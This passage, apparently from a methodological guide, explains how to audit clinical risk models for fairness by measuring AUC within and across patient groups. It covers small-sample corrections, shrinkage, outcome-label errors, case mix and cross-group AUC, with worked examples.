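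When combining data from several hospitals, the auditor should count only pairs of patients from the same hospital. Otherwise, if one hospital has sicker patients and the model gives them higher scores, many cross-hospital pairs will be easy to order, and the AUC will overstate how well the model ranks the group's patients at any single hospital.

Combining years also means that some patients appear more than once. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, a study of repeated tests on pigs, treated tests on the same animal as independent in some simulations. When those results were strongly related, the 95% intervals captured the true AUC only 63% to 82% of the time. The auditor should therefore resample patients, keeping all of a patient's stays together. Herlihy and colleagues saw the same problem in speech recognition data with 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers.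 When they treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender had a combined effect on errors beyond their separate effects, but that evidence disappeared when they averaged the recordings for each speaker.

Auditors can enlarge a small group by estimating missing race or ethnicity from patients' surnames and addresses. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) show in *De-Biasing the Bias* that mistakes in these estimates can distort the group's error rates, especially if the mistakes are related to the outcome or the prediction. They recommend recalculating the results under a range of assumptions about the mistakes. This widens the interval, so the extra patients may add less information than the same number of patients with recorded race or ethnicity.

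Even large databases have too few cases when groups are narrowly defined. Bonsu combined test patients from Boston with those from 208 other American hospitals, for a total of 50,650 patients, and defined 158 groups in advance. The data were sufficient to compare two models reliably in 75% of groups defined by one characteristic, 31% of those defined by two, and none of those defined by three.

### Finding the worst group in one half and scoring it in the other

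If no more patients are available, the auditor can at least remove the bias that comes from picking the lowest result. The auditor randomly splits the patients into two halves, finds the group with the lowest AUC in one half, and reports that group's AUC in the other. Chance errors in the first half don't affect the second, so the reported figure is an unbiased estimate of the chosen group's AUC.

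However, the chosen group may not be the one the model serves worst. The table below compares the methods for five groups, each with a standard error of 0.04 in the full data and 0.057 in each half.

| True AUCs | True minimum | Ordinary minimum, on average | Second-half AUC of the chosen group, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.753 | 0.80 |
| One 0.74, four 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.734 | 0.770 |

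When the groups are equal, splitting the data removes the error entirely. When one group is truly worse, the auditor correctly identifies it from the first half only 63% of the time. In the remaining cases, the auditor reports a group with a true AUC of 0.82, so the estimate of the worst-group AUC is too high on average. The ordinary minimum is closer to the true value in this example.

On average, the ordinary minimum is at or below the true minimum, and the second-half figure is at or above it. An auditor with enough data to split could therefore report both as a rough bracket. In any single audit, the true minimum can fall outside that bracket by chance.

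The main drawback of splitting the data is lower precision. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers some of the lost precision, but the group with the lowest AUC may differ between the halves. Splitting is pointless for a group with only four cases.

Rankings of groups in real data can be very unstable. Bonsu ranked the 158 groups by an index that combines mortality with the difference in AUC between two models. This ranking had almost no relation to the AUC differences in a separate set of patients (rank correlation 0.03). The index reflects disagreement between models rather than AUC itself, and the measures in the two sets of patients were not identical. Even so, the result is a good reason not to name the worst group from a single split.

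Statisticians have developed ways to use the data from both selection and validation. *Correcting for bias in the selection and validation of informative diagnostic tests* covers studies where researchers choose the most promising of several tests in one stage and validate it in another. One type of interval that accounts for this selection contained the true value in about 96% of simulated trials. These intervals are for proportions, so an auditor would have to adapt them for AUC.

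### Shrinking noisy estimates

Splitting discards information about a small group, whereas shrinkage adds information from the other groups. If most groups have AUCs near 0.80, a very low AUC in one tiny group is probably at least partly bad luck. Shrinkage moves each estimate towards the mean, and moves the least precise estimates furthest:

shrunken AUC = mean + τ² / (τ² + SE²) × (measured AUC − mean)

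Here τ is the standard deviation of the true AUCs across groups, and SE is the standard error of the measured AUC. Herlihy and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that the true AUCs and the measurement errors are normally distributed.

In the MIMIC-IV audit, AutoInt had an AUC of 0.546 in the smallest group of cancer patients, with an estimated standard error of 0.142. The table shows the result for two values of τ, assuming the mean over groups is 0.80.

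| True spread between groups (τ) | Weight on the group's own result | Shrunken AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4% | 0.789 | 0.73 to 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 33% | 0.716 | 0.56 to 0.88 |

The group looks almost average with the smaller τ but may have a serious problem with the larger one, even though the patients and the model are the same. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on τ, which the auditor has to estimate, and five groups, four of them small, contain very little information about it.

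Shrinkage can also hide a badly served group. If AutoInt ranked these patients at random, with a true AUC of 0.50, the shrunken estimate would still average 0.787 when τ is 0.03. Shrinkage reduces the average error over all groups, but it can make the error much larger for exceptional groups, which matter most in a fairness audit. It also has the greatest effect on small groups, which are often the minorities the audit was meant to protect.

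In the speech recognition data, Herlihy and colleagues' method moved the highest and lowest error rates towards the mean. Black men had the highest error rate, so the systems looked somewhat better for them than in the raw results. The estimates moved further when they averaged each speaker's recordings, because each group then had far fewer data points.

Because of this objection, a model should not pass an audit on a shrunken AUC alone. But the raw AUC of 0.546 is also a poor predictor of how the model will perform for the next hundred patients in the group. A reasonable compromise is to publish the raw AUC and its interval alongside shrunken AUCs for at least two plausible values of τ. A shrunken AUC that is low even with a small τ is much stronger evidence of a problem.

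### Groups defined by several characteristics

The overall mean may be the wrong target for shrinkage in a group such as Hispanic women over 80. Suppose a model has an overall AUC of 0.80, but its AUC is 0.04 lower for women and 0.03 lower for patients over 80. It would make sense to shrink a noisy estimate for women over 80 towards about 0.73, the AUC expected after subtracting both differences.

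Herlihy and colleagues use structured regression to estimate performance in small groups. They treat each group's measured result as the sum of an overall level, an effect for each characteristic, effects for clinical differences such as earlier hospital visits, and an effect unique to the group. The method gives more weight to precise results and penalizes large effects. It reproduces the raw results if there is no penalty and gives every group the same value if the penalty is very large. They choose a penalty in between by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests predictions on held-back data.

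One method for estimating performance in small groups was tested on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days, using records from 130 American hospitals. The model's results on 73,988 admissions were treated as the truth, and the method was used to estimate them from each of 20 samples of 5,000. Four categories of race, four age bands and two genders made 32 groups. In a sample of 5,000, eight of the groups had fewer than ten patients, and there were only six Hispanic women over 80.

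Herlihy and colleagues tested six measures, including AUC, and found that structured regression and two simpler forms of shrinkage were much more accurate than calculating each group's result separately. The improvement was largest in groups of 25 or fewer, where structured regression tended to do best. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. A competing method gave even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

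This test may make shrinkage look more accurate for AUC than it is. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation in AUC between the groups in a sample, and moving estimates towards a common value works well when the true values are similar. They caution that the samples were too small to establish equal performance on measures like these. The test shows that shrinkage improves the typical estimate, but not that shrinkage would identify a group with an unusually low AUC.

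Structured regression is most likely to fail when a problem affects only people with a particular combination of traits. In the income data used by Lahoti and colleagues, adding the separate effects of race and sex would predict a high AUC for Black women, but their AUC was the lowest of the four groups. The method can detect such an exception because it includes an effect unique to each group, but in a small group the penalty may remove most of that effect.

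*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) makes estimates for small groups more precise by also using data from patients whose outcomes have not yet been recorded, for instance because a doctor would have to read their notes. According to the paper, an earlier method of this kind relied on a particular statistical model and could give very precise but wrong estimates when that model did not fit the data. The same risk applies to any method that fills in missing information about a small group.

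### Measuring the spread between groups

An auditor who wants to know whether performance varies across groups, rather than which group is worst, can avoid using the minimum and maximum. *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, by Kristian Lum, Yunfeng Zhang and Amanda Bower (2022), examined six measures of difference between groups. Three of them, including the gap between the highest and lowest result, depend on extreme values, while the other three, including the variance, use all the groups.

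Lum and colleagues divided 5,000 simulated people into equal groups, varying the number of groups from 5 to 150. All six measures overestimated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. This can mislead an auditor who compares disparities across characteristics. A text classifier might seem more unequal between 40 languages than between 15 age bands only because dividing the data by language makes smaller groups.

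The variance has an advantage over the other measures, because the size of its bias has a simple formula. The measured results vary both because the true results differ and because each measurement contains an error. On average, the errors add the mean of the squared standard errors, so the auditor can subtract it:

corrected variance = variance of the group results − average squared standard error

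Lum and colleagues credit this correction to the statistician William Cochran, who published it in 1954. If the corrected value is negative, they set it to zero.

Suppose five groups have AUCs of 0.86, 0.84, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.72, each with a standard error of 0.04. The variance of these AUCs is 0.0030. Subtracting the squared standard error, 0.0016, leaves 0.0014, so the estimated standard deviation of the true AUCs is 0.037, compared with 0.055 before the correction. The corrected value can also serve as τ in the shrinkage formula, which would move the lowest AUC from 0.72 to 0.763. If the standard errors were 0.06, the squared standard error would exceed the variance and the estimate would be set to zero.

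The corrected variance also needs a confidence interval, but the ordinary bootstrap gives the wrong one. The five measured AUCs already contain sampling error, and resampling the patients adds a second round. In the example, the variance of the resampled AUCs would average about 0.0046, and subtracting 0.0016 once would only return it to 0.0030, the uncorrected value. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both rounds of error, which they call a double correction.

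The test used 100 simulated groups containing 5,000 people in total. In some simulations the model was 80% accurate in every group, and in others its accuracy ranged from 10% to 90%. The table shows how often a 95% bootstrap interval captured the true variance.

| True performance and group sizes | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal performance, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
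| Equal performance, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal performance, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal performance, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were truly equal, the intervals from the first two methods always excluded zero, so an auditor who relied on either method would have reported a disparity every time.

Lum and colleagues then applied the method to the Adult data, census records of 48,842 people, using a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. They compared five racial groups and eight age bands. The oldest band made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. Without correction, the intervals indicated clear differences in sensitivity by both race and age. With the double correction, both intervals included zero, so the data were insufficient to establish a difference, although the model may still have performed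 unequally.

These tests used proportions such as accuracy and sensitivity. The first correction also works for AUC, given a good standard error for each group. For the second correction, subtracting the average squared standard error twice is a reasonable approximation. Both corrections assume that the groups share no patients. When groups overlap, their errors tend to be positively correlated and the formula subtracts too much, so the auditor should measure the spread for one characteristic at a time.

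The spread is more reliable than the gap when there are many groups, but it does not show which patients are affected. An unusually high AUC increases it just as an unusually low one does, and levelling down reduces both the spread and the gap. The spread is more useful for choosing which characteristics to investigate than for judging whether a model is acceptable.

### Minimum-size rules

Many auditors leave out groups below a certain size. The right limit depends on what they want to learn. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate how large a group must be before a test could detect unequal treatment. If a model gives 90% of people an unfavourable prediction, a group needs at least 35 members, even if all of them receive unfavourable predictions, for the difference to be significant.

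AUC has a similar limit. In a group with one case and 17 non-cases, a model that ranks patients at random will put the case first one time in 18, or 5.6% of the time, so even a perfect result would just miss significance at the usual 5% level. With two cases, a perfect result would be convincing evidence that the ranking is better than random. But to estimate an AUC of 0.80 to within 0.10, the auditor needs about 29 cases if 10% of patients have the outcome.

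A strict minimum number of events per group can exclude almost every minority. If Meng and colleagues had required 100 deaths per ethnicity category, their audit would have kept only White patients (about 385 deaths) and patients of unknown ethnicity (about 128). The Black, Hispanic, Asian and "other" groups had between about 16 and 47 deaths each, so the audit could not have compared known ethnic groups with each other.

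Such exclusions can make a model look fairer than the evidence supports. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* (Zhang, 2026) tested a model on 126 older people in Nanjing. The study gives no AUC for the four people aged 80 or over, or for the 13 with a college education. The AUC was 0.727 for the 25 people with primary education or less, compared with 0.960 and 0.987 for the two middle education groups. The study still describes performance across groups as broadly comparable.

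The paper gives no confidence interval for the AUC of 0.727. If about two-thirds of the 25 people were cases, as in the whole sample, the Hanley–McNeil interval would be roughly 0.52 to 0.93. An interval this wide does not prove that the model performs worse in this group, but it does not support the claim of comparable performance either. Perhaps only eight people were non-cases, so a rule that set a minimum only for the number of cases would not have identified the weakness.

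Another approach keeps small groups but gives them less weight, for instance by multiplying each group's shortfall by its share of the patients. Ferrara and colleagues cite the objection that this may fail to protect small groups even from severe unfairness. In the earlier comparison of four models, model A's AUC in group 5 was 0.26 below its best, but the group had only 2% of the patients. Its weighted shortfall would be 0.005, less than that of a group with 20% of the patients and an AUC 0.03 below the best.

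The amount of data also affects which disparities an audit finds. *KAISEN* tested 15 characteristics on synthetic patient data and counted how often each produced a significant difference in error rates. This count correlated moderately with the size of the difference (rank correlation 0.56) and more strongly with that size divided by the smallest difference detectable with the available data (0.78).

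A graded rule keeps more information than a single cut-off. If a group has fewer than about ten cases or ten non-cases, the auditor can publish the counts and a cautious interval but leave the group out of the minimum. If it has more than that but fewer than planned, the auditor can report the AUC with its interval, and the hospital should look for more patients if the AUC is low. If the minimum leaves out any groups, its label should list them.

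## Finding out why a group's AUC is low

A group can have a low AUC even when the model is sound and the group has enough patients to rule out chance. AUC depends on both how accurately the model estimates risk and how much risk varies within the group. Even a good model has difficulty ranking patients whose risks are nearly the same.

### Exact risks and unequal AUCs

Suppose a model gives every patient exactly the right risk in two groups, P and Q, of 1,000 patients each. The average risk is 16% in both groups, but individual patients' risks vary more in group P than in group Q.

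| | Lower-risk half | Higher-risk half | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group P | 2% risk: 10 cases, 490 non-cases | 30% risk: 150 cases, 350 non-cases | 0.76 |
| Group Q | 10% risk: 50 cases, 450 non-cases | 22% risk: 110 cases, 390 non-cases | 0.61 |

Each group has 160 cases and 840 non-cases, which make 134,400 case/non-case pairs. In group P, the 150 cases in the higher-risk half outrank the 490 non-cases in the lower-risk half, so 73,500 pairs are in the right order. Another 57,400 pairs are tied and count half, which brings the total to 102,200 and gives an AUC of 0.76. The same count for group Q gives 82,200 pairs and an AUC of 0.61.

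Nobody could raise the AUC of 0.61 by improving the model with the same information, because its risks are already exact. When a model's risks are exact, its AUC follows from the risks alone:

AUC = 0.5 + D / (4 × m × (1 − m))

Here m is the group's average risk, and D is the average difference in risk between two randomly chosen patients. D is 0.14 in group P and 0.06 in group Q. Because D can differ this much, no single AUC separates good models from bad ones. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, 0.8 might count as high in a field with strong predictors, and 0.6 in a field where prediction is harder.

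The same effect appears in real data. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) examined QRISK2, a British equation for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, in 364 general practices. The average C statistic, the equivalent of AUC for outcomes that develop over time, was 0.83, but the value in a new practice could plausibly be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.88. The C statistic was about 0.05 higher for each five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages, and it was lower in practices with a higher average age. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, a review of American heart-risk equations, found the same two patterns across studies.

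Equal AUCs need explaining as much as unequal ones, because greater variation within a group can hide the fact that the predictors work less well in it. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* examined a statistical test that compares a model's AUC in two populations. The test found no difference when the second population was more varied but the predictors worked less well in it, because the two effects offset each other.

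### Mortality and AUC in the MIMIC-IV audit

Meng and colleagues found lower AUCs in groups with higher mortality, with a correlation of −0.922. Case mix is an obvious possible explanation, especially for age groups, because patients in the same age band are more alike in risk.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups overlap. An 85-year-old widow on Medicare, for example, belongs to three groups with high mortality. Several points in the correlation may therefore reflect the same difference between old and young patients. The p-value Meng and colleagues report, below 0.00001, would be valid only if the groups were independent.

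Higher mortality does not by itself lower AUC. If the odds of the outcome doubled for every patient in group P, the average risk would rise from 16% to 25%, and the AUC would rise slightly, from 0.76 to 0.78. Case mix could explain the pattern only if patients in the groups with higher mortality were also more alike.

Patients within an age band are more alike than patients overall, but only slightly. The median age in the MIMIC-IV data was 67 among survivors and 74 among patients who died, and the two age distributions overlap so much that age alone would give an AUC of only about 0.62. The networks' overall AUCs were 0.90 to 0.955, so they must rely mostly on other information. If ages and scores are roughly normally distributed among both survivors and those who died, comparing only patients of exactly the same age would lower an AUC of 0.940 to about 0.936, and the AUC of AutoInt, the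 weakest network, from 0.900 to about 0.893. Real bands are wider, so the loss would be smaller. The narrower range of ages therefore cannot account for most of the largest gap between groups, which was 0.08.

Case mix could still matter if older patients are also more alike in other ways. Many young patients in intensive care may be almost certain to survive while a few are desperately ill, whereas most patients over 78 may have a serious risk of dying. For case mix alone to produce an AUC of 0.96 in the youngest band and 0.88 in the oldest, the spread of risk (in log-odds) would have to be about a third smaller in the oldest. That is possible, but Meng and colleagues did not publish each group's predicted risks or calibration, so readers cannot check.

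A shortage of training data is a less likely explanation. The age bands are quartiles, so each had about 6,450 stays for training, and the oldest band had the most deaths to learn from. Meng and colleagues also found little evidence that a group's share of the data affected its AUC. Another possible explanation is that some deaths follow a decision to stop treatment. Such decisions may be more common among older patients, and the networks had no information about patients' wishes.

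*Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The AUC was 0.928 in patients under 40, where 27% of records were cases, and 0.887 in those aged 70 to 84, where 57% were. The study notes that this is consistent with a difference in case mix but does not establish it as the cause. If case mix were the only difference, the predicted risks should have been equally accurate in both groups, but the calibration error was larger in the older group (0.136 against 0.096).

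### Wrong or missing outcomes

Petersen and colleagues recommend checking first whether a difference in performance is real. An auditor measures AUC against recorded outcomes, and the records may be wrong more often in one group than in another.

Random errors make a model look worse than it is. If a share a of the recorded cases are really non-cases, and a share b of the recorded non-cases are really cases, then:

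measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

A group with more labelling errors can have a lower AUC even if the model is just as good for it. Zhang and colleagues checked "normal" labels on chest X-rays and found that only 64.1% were correct. If such errors were random and the other labels were correct, a true AUC of 0.90 for recognizing normal images would be measured as 0.76.

Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can make a poor model look good. Suppose a group has 500 patients who visit a doctor often and 500 who visit rarely, and 100 patients in each half have a disease. Doctors diagnose 90 of the ill patients who visit often, but only 10 of those who visit rarely. A model that simply gives higher scores to frequent visitors has an AUC of 0.72 against the recorded diagnoses. Against the true disease its AUC is 0.50, which is no better than chance. If the test data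 contain the same bias as the training data, an ordinary audit cannot detect this. Petersen and colleagues cite a real algorithm with a related flaw. It used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs, which ignored racial differences in access to care, and its risk scores were severely biased.

To check for labelling errors, clinicians can review a sample of records from each group without seeing the model's scores. The auditor can also compare the recorded outcome with another measure of health. If patients from two groups have the same recorded risk but one group has worse laboratory results, the outcome probably misses illness in that group. Neither check is conclusive, and Petersen and colleagues warn that the data alone cannot show whether a group difference is real or caused by biased labels. Death is harder to mislabel than a diagnosis, but Meng and colleagues predicted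 death in hospital, so a patient who went home to die would count as a survivor.

Selective testing can also lower a group's AUC. Often the outcome is known only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. Suppose a third of a group has a risk of 2%, a third 10% and a third 30%. A model that predicts these risks exactly has an AUC of 0.76. If doctors test only the two higher-risk thirds, the AUC among tested patients falls to 0.66, because the lowest-risk patients, who are the easiest to rank, are left out. In another group with the same risks, where doctors test everyone, the AUC would still be 0.76. Counting untested patients as non-cases does not solve this, because some of them are undiagnosed cases.

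An auditor can check for selective testing by comparing how often doctors tested patients from each group who had the same predicted risk. If doctors tested one group less often but a larger share of its tests were positive, they may have waited for stronger signs of illness before testing that group. Testing a random sample of patients from each group would give the strongest evidence, but it costs money and is not always ethical.

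### A model that falls short or a harder task

Once the outcomes seem trustworthy, the low AUC may have two kinds of cause. The model may rank the group's patients less well than a better model would, or the group may be harder to predict even for the best possible model. Petersen and colleagues make this distinction precise by dividing a model's average squared error in a group into parts:

expected squared error = squared bias + variance + irreducible error

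Bias is the distance between the best possible prediction and what the model would predict on average if developers retrained it many times on new data. Variance is how much its predictions would change between those retrainings. Irreducible error remains even for the best possible model, because the available information does not fully determine the outcome. A shortage of training data from a group can increase the bias and the variance but not the irreducible error. The equation does not apply exactly to AUC, but the available information also limits how high a model's AUC can be. In group Q, that limit is 0.61.

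**Too little training data.** A developer can train the model on increasing numbers of patients from the group and plot the group's AUC each time. More patients would probably help if the AUC is still rising at the end, but probably not if it levelled off long before. A hospital that bought its model usually cannot retrain it and has to ask the vendor to run this test.

The effect of more data is hard to predict. Petersen and colleagues discuss a study in which models detected chest diseases less well in whichever sex was scarce in the training data. But for two conditions, a collapsed lung and thickening of the lining around the lungs, performance was worse in women even when the models trained only on women. In a brain-scan study by Petersen's own team, replacing some of the men in the training data with women slightly improved the detection of Alzheimer's disease in both sexes. One possible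 reason is that when the same signs indicate disease in two groups but are less noisy in one, the model can learn more about both groups from examples in the less noisy one.

A group's AUC can be low because the predictors are weak or badly measured for that group. Breast tissue partly obscures the chest on an X-ray, which may be why even a model trained only on women performed worse on women. Petersen and colleagues also note that abdominal ultrasound gives poorer images in obese patients, and that fluctuating hormone levels matter for many diagnoses in women but are often missing from the data. Collecting the same measurements from more patients would not solve these problems.

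Missing tests can also lower a group's AUC. Meng and colleagues replaced each missing measurement with its average in the training data. This gives every patient without the test the same value, so if doctors order fewer tests in one group, the model has less information to tell that group's patients apart. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* notes that few researchers have studied how filling in missing data affects fairness. An auditor can start by comparing, across groups, how often each important predictor is missing and how old its measurements are. A stronger check is to collect the missing measurement, or a better one, for a sample of patients, refit the model with it, and see whether the group's AUC rises on new patients.

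**The model may fit the group badly.** The same blood pressure or laboratory value may imply a different risk in different groups, so a model trained mostly on one group may be wrong about another. Calibration within the group is a useful first check. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) argues that when a model predicts a future outcome from its causes, a change in case mix alters AUC but not calibration. When a model diagnoses a disease from its effects, a change in how common the disease is alters calibration but not AUC. Poor calibration in a group is therefore a sign that a mortality model has a problem beyond case mix. For a diagnostic model, it may only mean that the disease is more common in one group.

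An auditor can also put a group's predicted risks into the formula for exact risks and compare the result with the measured AUC. Suppose a model gives the patients in group Q risks of 2% and 30% instead of the correct 10% and 22%. The formula gives an expected AUC of 0.76, but the measured AUC is 0.61, so the predictions are too extreme. Correcting them would improve treatment decisions, but the AUC would stay at 0.61 because the ranking would not change. To find out whether a better ranking is possible, a developer has to fit a new model to the group's own data and test it on other patients from the group.

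A model may fit only part of a group poorly. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) proposes a method that repeatedly divides patients by their characteristics to find where predictions and outcomes diverge. The method could show, for instance, that a model fails only for older women with kidney disease.

None of these checks can prove that a group's AUC has reached its limit. A model that gave everyone in group P a risk of 16% would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUC of 0.50, just as it would in a group where everyone really had a risk of 16%. If several very different models reach about the same AUC, another model using the same predictors probably wouldn't do much better. But a predictor that nobody has measured might still separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

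### What to expect from the best possible model

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) asked when it is reasonable to expect equal performance across groups. They found no setting in which even the best possible model, with unlimited data from the right patients, was guaranteed to perform equally well for every group on every measure.

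Pfohl and colleagues describe each setting with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In some diagrams, an arrow runs from a patient's characteristics to the outcome, as when high blood pressure leads to a stroke. In others, it runs from a disease to its signs, as when pneumonia produces a shadow on an X-ray. They connect race or sex to the rest of the diagram with a two-headed arrow rather than treating it as a direct cause. The two-headed arrow stands for unmeasured factors that differ between groups, such as living conditions.

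| Setting | How the groups differ | What can account for unequal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Their characteristics differ, but the same characteristics mean the same risk | The patients' characteristics |
| Outcome shift | The same characteristics mean a different risk | The distribution of risk scores, if the model uses group membership and is the best possible |
| Label shift | The disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both | The share of patients who are cases, if the model ignores group membership |
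| Presentation shift | The disease is equally common but looks different | The distribution of risk scores, if the model uses group membership and is the best possible |

Label shift alone should not cause an AUC gap, because AUC does not depend on how common cases are. If cases look the same in both groups, and so do non-cases, a model that ignores group membership should have the same AUC in both. An AUC gap too large to be due to chance therefore means that something other than how common cases are also differs.

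Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted comparison to test these explanations. The auditor chooses a possible explanation, such as the patients' characteristics, and weights every patient in the population by the probability that someone with those characteristics belongs to the group. The weighted population then has the same mix of characteristics as the group. If the model performs equally well on both, the characteristics account for the difference in performance between the group and the unweighted population.

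Suppose a model sorts 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients into two risk levels. In both age groups, 5% of patients at the low level and 40% at the high level are cases. But 500 of the younger patients are at the low level, compared with 200 of the older ones. The AUC is 0.75 for younger patients and 0.63 for older ones. Weighting each of the 700 patients at the low level by 200/700 and each of the 1,300 at the high level by 800/1,300 gives the whole population the older group's mix of risk levels. The AUC of the weighted population is also 0.63, so the different mix of risk levels accounts for the whole difference between the two groups' AUCs.

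Suppose instead that 20% of the older patients at the low level are cases. The older group's AUC falls to 0.57, while the weighted population's is 0.61. The difference of 0.04 shows that the proportion of cases at a given risk level is different for older patients. The weighted population includes the older patients, so this difference understates the problem. Weighting only the younger patients would give 0.63 and a difference of 0.06. Pfohl and colleagues mention comparing two groups directly in this way, but warn that the result is unstable if some kinds of patient are rare in the comparison group.

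Tests of the method on simulated data for each setting generally matched the theory, including for AUC. Further tests used California census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 and who had public health insurance. For income, differences between racial and ethnic groups and the whole population were due partly to characteristics such as age, education and occupation. For public insurance, the available characteristics generally did not explain the differences, and adding each person's race or ethnicity as an input improved the model's predictions for nearly every group.

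A serious weakness of the method is that it can fail to reveal a poor model. Under covariate shift, any model that ignores group membership passes the test for characteristics, however bad it is, because it performs equally well or badly for similar patients in every group. For example, a model might predict badly for patients with kidney disease because few of them were in the training data. If kidney disease is more common among Black patients, weighting by kidney disease would account for their low AUC, even though more data could have raised it. A successful weighted comparison therefore shows which patients the model ranks badly, but not whether it could rank them better.

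The test is also uninformative when the characteristics reveal the group. If a model can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, for example, few men have images that resemble a woman's. The weighted population then consists almost entirely of the group itself, so the comparison succeeds whatever the cause of the low AUC. A model can also look well calibrated in every group in the data and still be wrong about the patients the hospital will treat. This can happen when a patient's chance of appearing in the data depends on the outcome together with the group or other characteristics. An auditor needs to know how patients entered the data to recognize this problem.

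### When the explanation is itself unfair

A gap in AUC can harm patients even when case mix explains it. Suppose a hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, which is half of the patients in both group P and group Q. Treatment reaches 94% of future cases in group P but only 69% in group Q, even though every predicted risk is exact. Case mix explains the difference, but the hospital still misses five times as many future cases in group Q. Its clinicians need to know that a low predicted risk is less reassuring in group Q.

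The factor that explains a group's low AUC may itself be unjust. Suppose doctors order fewer blood tests for Black patients than for equally ill White patients, and the model ranks Black patients less well as a result. If the auditor weights patients by the number of tests they had, the gap may disappear. The calculation would be correct, but the auditor would be treating unequal care as an innocent difference between patients. Pfohl and colleagues recognize that differences in the data often come from unequal social conditions, and they recommend reporting weighted comparisons alongside the ordinary group results. Before adjusting for a difference, an auditor should ask whether the hospital would be willing to defend it to the patients concerned.

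A gap in AUC between groups is not always unfair. For example, the deaths of very old patients may be hard to predict even with excellent care and complete records. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* reasonably argues that whether a difference in performance is unfair depends on its size, what the model is for and whom it affects. A low AUC matters less if the score only helps a manager plan staffing than if it determines which patients get a specialist's attention.

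A task that is harder for one group may become easier with different measurements. Petersen and colleagues argue that none of the causes they discuss makes a gap impossible to fix, and that hospitals can often improve results for the worse-served group without levelling down. They cite researchers who took models that classify skin diseases, trained them further on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, and greatly reduced the differences in performance between skin colours.

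## What AUC within groups leaves out

A model can rank patients perfectly within each group and still serve one group much worse than another. Suppose a hospital scores eight patients from two groups.

| | Scores of cases | Scores of non-cases |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2 |

Within each group, every case scores higher than every non-case, so both group AUCs, their minimum and their macro-average are all 1, and the AUC gap is zero. But if staff flag every patient who scores 0.55 or more, they flag everyone in group 1, including two non-cases, and nobody in group 2, where they miss two cases.

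The overall AUC is only 0.75, because both cases in group 2 rank below both non-cases in group 1, which puts 4 of the 16 pairs in the wrong order. Testing more patients would not reveal this problem in the group AUCs, because each one compares only patients within the same group.

### How overall AUC breaks down

Let pₐ be group a's share of all cases, and q_b group b's share of all non-cases. A randomly chosen pair then consists of a case from a and a non-case from b with probability pₐ × q_b. If X(a, b) is the share of those pairs that the model puts in the right order, adding up over every combination of groups gives:

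overall AUC = sum over all a and b of pₐ × q_b × X(a, b)

X is a group's own AUC when a and b are the same group, and a cross-group AUC when they differ. In the example, each group has half the cases and half the non-cases, so all four weights are 0.25, and the sum is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 0.75.

If five groups have equal sizes and equal case rates, a fifth of all pairs of a case and a non-case lie within a group. The minimum and macro-average AUC do not include the other four-fifths.

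Reporting the overall AUC as well helps only if the groups are large. Suppose group 2 had 5% of the cases and 5% of the non-cases, with the scores ordered as before. The misranked pairs would be 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75% of the total, so the overall AUC would be about 0.95. The hospital would see this figure and a minimum AUC of 1, even though every case in group 2 ranked below every non-case in group 1.

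### Cross-group AUC

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed reporting the cross-group terms, which they call xAUC. Two groups have two xAUCs, one in each direction. In the example, cases from group 1 always outrank non-cases from group 2, and cases from group 2 never outrank non-cases from group 1.

Kallus and Zhou's main example is COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. When the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS's error rates differed by race, the company behind the score replied, in part, that its AUC was similar for Black and White defendants. Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on the same data and found AUCs of 0.737 for Black people and 0.701 for White people. But in pairs of a Black person who did not reoffend and a White person who reoffended violently, the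 model ranked the Black person as safer only 60% of the time. With the races reversed, it ranked the person who did not reoffend as safer 81% of the time.

They found a smaller difference in a medical example, which predicted coronary heart disease within ten years for 4,658 people in the Framingham study. The AUC was 0.768 for both men and women. But men who developed the disease scored higher than women who did not in 79.5% of pairs, while women who developed it scored higher than men who did not in 73.7%. The difference is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. If a clinic offered prevention to the highest scores first, women who were going to develop the disease would more often wait behind men who were not.

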